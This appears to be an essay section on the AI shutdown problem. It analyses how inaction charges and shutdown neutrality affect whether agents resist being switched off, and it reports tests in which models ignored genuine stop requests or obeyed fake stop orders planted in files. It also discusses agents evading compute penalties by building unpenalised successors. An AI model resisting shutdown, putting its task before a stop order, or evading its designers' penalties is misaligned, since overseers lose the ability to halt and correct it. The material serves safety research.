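The off-switch game gives shutdown a value of zero, but a charge on inaction can make that value negative. Suppose the charge keeps building while the robot is off, for a total of 12, and the robot is considering an action that is equally likely to gain 20 or lose 10. Proposing the action and waiting is now worth 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 12, or 4, which is less than the 5 from acting alone. Even if the robot knew the action was harmful, it would rather act and lose 10 than be switched off and lose 12.

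The designer could instead end the charge at shutdown. Suppose an agent has 50 steps left in its shift, is charged 0.2 for each idle step, and expects to be idle for half of them. If it stays on, it expects a total charge of 5. If somebody switches it off, the total is 10 if the charge continues after shutdown and 0 if it ends at shutdown. The table shows how much the agent gains by staying on.

| | Remaining work worth 3 | Remaining work worth 12 |
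|---|---|---|
| No charge on inaction | 3 | 12 |
| Charge continues after shutdown | 8 | 17 |
| Charge ends at shutdown | −2 | 7 |

Even without a charge on inaction, the agent has a reason to stay on because it values its remaining work. A charge that continues after shutdown strengthens that reason, while one that ends at shutdown weakens it, so that an agent with poor prospects does better by switching itself off.

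In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a more general result for an idealised agent that knows its environment and values termination at zero. The agent avoids actions that lead to certain termination if its rewards are never negative, and seeks them if its rewards are all negative. Subtracting the same amount from every reward can therefore turn an agent that avoids shutdown into one that seeks it. The researchers suggest using this as a safety device to make an agent destroy itself if it becomes too capable, but admit that such an agent would itself be a risk. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that an agent that seeks shutdown is fairly safe but not very useful.

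Another idea is to give the agent, at shutdown, the reward it would otherwise have received. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that a simple version of this can fail. Suppose an agent that reaches the off button expects a reward of 3 from that point on, so the designer gives it 3 if someone presses the button. If a route that avoids the button yields 7, the agent still takes that route.

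### Agents that don't mind when they stop

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to be neutral about when people shut them down. Such an agent has preferences between possible "lives" of the same length, but none between lives of different lengths. With some further assumptions about competent agents, Thornley proves that it will never pay a cost just to make a longer or shorter life more likely. In one of his examples, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it:

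| | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips if shutdown is early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown is late | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length of time it might run. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip in both cases, so it allows shutdown.

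Neutrality also removes the incentives created by the two ways of counting time. In a shift of fixed length, two lives of the same length include the same amount of time switched off, so any charge for that time cancels out when the agent compares them. The agent has no reason to shut down early to escape future idle charges, because it has no preference between a short life and a long one.

A flat charge could also give an agent a reason to tamper with its off switch. Thornley's argument requires that resisting shutdown leaves the agent worse off. But if the agent is idle and tampering counts as activity, tampering avoids the charge of 0.2 a step. Even a neutral agent might then tamper, if no other activity would leave it better off. A charge for unmet need doesn't create this incentive, as long as tampering does nothing to meet the need.

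Thornley also acknowledges that a neutral agent might block shutdown by accident, for example by building a factory on top of the only off button. He recommends having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that neutrality reduces performance. He describes small grid worlds where an agent collects coins and can press a button to make the game last longer. An ordinary agent often presses the button to collect more coins, but neutral agents randomise between the short game and the long one, however many extra coins the long game offers. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still make long-term investments. Offered 1 dollar now or 3 dollars one step later, his agent adds up what each choice yields in a short life and a long one. Taking the dollar now gives 1 + 1 and waiting gives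 0 + 3, so the agent waits. But Thorstad's objection still applies when an agent ought to keep itself running. For example, a neutral valve agent might not give up anything to recharge its own battery.

How much performance is worth giving up depends partly on how often agents resist shutdown. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into recorded tasks and gave seven models a way to check that the request was genuine. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8 percent of the time on software bugs, 3.6 percent on command-line tasks and 1.4 percent in recorded sessions with developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7 percent on the command-line tasks.

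One request said the agent had used 95 percent of its token budget and must stop at once. Kimi K3 treated this as pressure to finish, writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." In each of the three settings, agents treated the request as a deadline in fewer than 5 percent of failures and put the task first in between 12 and 26 percent. These figures come from the reasons the models stated, which may not be the real causes. The tests also didn't charge the agents for inaction, so they can't show whether a charge would make resistance more common. But a charge for unfinished work would give an agent one more reason to put the task first.

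### Penalties on thinking

A charge on inaction also penalises thinking, and some people hope that this could make agents safer. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, a tentative forum post, suggests charging an agent for the computation it uses to choose a plan. In the post's simplest model, each plan has a random value between 0 and 1 and costs c to find. If the best plan so far is worth m, looking at one more gains (1 − m)²/2 on average. The agent should therefore stop when

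m ≥ 1 − √(2c).

If c is 0.02, the agent accepts the first plan worth at least 0.8 and examines five plans on average. If c is 0.0002, it accepts the first plan worth at least 0.98 and examines 50 on average.

A shorter search may be safer because the highest-scoring plans sometimes exploit a mistake in the objective. If one plan in 1,000 does this, an agent that examines five plans has about a 0.5 percent chance of finding one, compared with 63 percent for an agent that examines 1,000.

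An agent could evade the penalty by having another program do its thinking, or by building a successor that isn't penalized for thinking. The post argues that even a flawed penalty gives some protection against this, since an agent that searches very little is unlikely to discover how to evade it, but this protection weakens over time. If the agent has a 0.5 percent chance of evading the penalty at each decision, the chance that it has done so is 39 percent after 100 decisions and 92 percent after 500. It can then search without restraint, so its mild behaviour may end suddenly. A designer who tested it on only a few decisions would probably see nothing wrong.

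The post's author doesn't expect a simple version to work reliably, and notes that the agent might give up or switch itself off once further computation isn't worth the charge. *Laziness in AI*, another forum post, proposes penalising hard work in general. One commenter objects that a lazy agent couldn't do anything particularly complex.

A penalty on thinking also applies equally to searching for loopholes and searching for side effects. An agent that accepts the first adequate plan may never work out whom the plan would harm. Some evidence suggests that pressure to be quick does the most damage on difficult tasks. *ProCredit* (2026) reports that when training discounted later rewards, language-model agents took fewer turns and lost accuracy mainly on medium and hard tasks.

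Designers can reduce this problem by rewarding speed only when the result is good. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) rewards short reasoning only if the answer is correct, so a model can't earn that reward by giving up quickly. Every correct answer also gets a guaranteed minimum reward. This method requires a reliable way to check answers, and it would also reward an agent that skipped a safety check and happened to be right.

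### Who sets the costs?

Someone other than the agent should set the charges for needless actions and missed needs, because the agent could reduce its own charges by declaring most needs unimportant.

User feedback helps designers set the charge for interrupting, because people dismiss unwanted offers or mute the assistant. It is a poor guide to the charge for inaction, since users can't complain about help they never knew was available. A designer who relies on feedback alone will probably make the assistant intervene too rarely. The users may also not be the people at risk. For example, a building manager may resent every needless valve closure, but a flood would harm the people downstairs.

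Records of past harm can fill some of this gap, and rough figures are often enough. Suppose a needless closure costs 10 and repair bills suggest that a missed leak costs from 45 to 180. The action threshold is then between about 0.05 and 0.18. An agent that puts the chance of a leak at 0.30 should close the valve wherever the true cost falls in that range, and at 0.02 it should leave the valve open. The designer needs a better estimate, or a person's judgment, only when the chance of a leak falls between the two thresholds.

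Rules for a whole domain are more useful where errors are rare but severe, because there are few past cases from which to estimate the harm. A hospital might require an agent to report every alarm of a certain kind, and a bank might forbid large transfers without approval. Such rules are easy to check and make it clear who is responsible, but they don't adapt when circumstances change. One reasonable arrangement is for the operator or a regulator to set the rules, for the charges within those rules to be based on records of past harm, and for users to adjust only the charge for interrupting them.

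### Should the default be to do nothing?

Even when nobody knows well how much harm acting or waiting would do, a designer has to choose what the agent does in doubtful cases. One argument for inaction is that people can often make up for a delay more easily than undo a mistaken action. Another is that current agents overreach, as many did in the HALO study. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests.

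Too much caution is also a fault, and one model in HALO was often wrong to stay silent. An agent that stops too readily also gives outsiders a way to disable it. Biyani and colleagues hid fake stop orders in files and query results that agents read during command-line tasks. The agents could not check who had sent the order, either in this test or in a matching set of genuine requests.

| Model | Ignored a genuine request | Obeyed a planted one |
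|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Most of the models that stopped reliably for genuine requests were also easy to stop with a planted one. The test counted stops but didn't measure any resulting harm, which would depend on the job. Stopping an agent that is fixing a software bug may waste an hour, but stopping the valve agent during a leak could flood a building.

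Giving agents better information can help more than making them more inclined to act or to hold back. When agents could check the signature on a genuine request, Fable 5's failure rate on these tasks fell from 23.0 percent to zero, and Kimi K3's fell from 29.1 percent to 3.9 percent. DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't improve. Its failure rate was 6.7 percent without the check and 8.5 percent with it.

The right default also depends on what happens while the agent does nothing. An email assistant that stays silent usually leaves its user no worse off, but an agent that suspects a burst pipe should close the valve first and check afterwards. For a car that can't tell whether the road ahead is clear, the cautious default is to brake.
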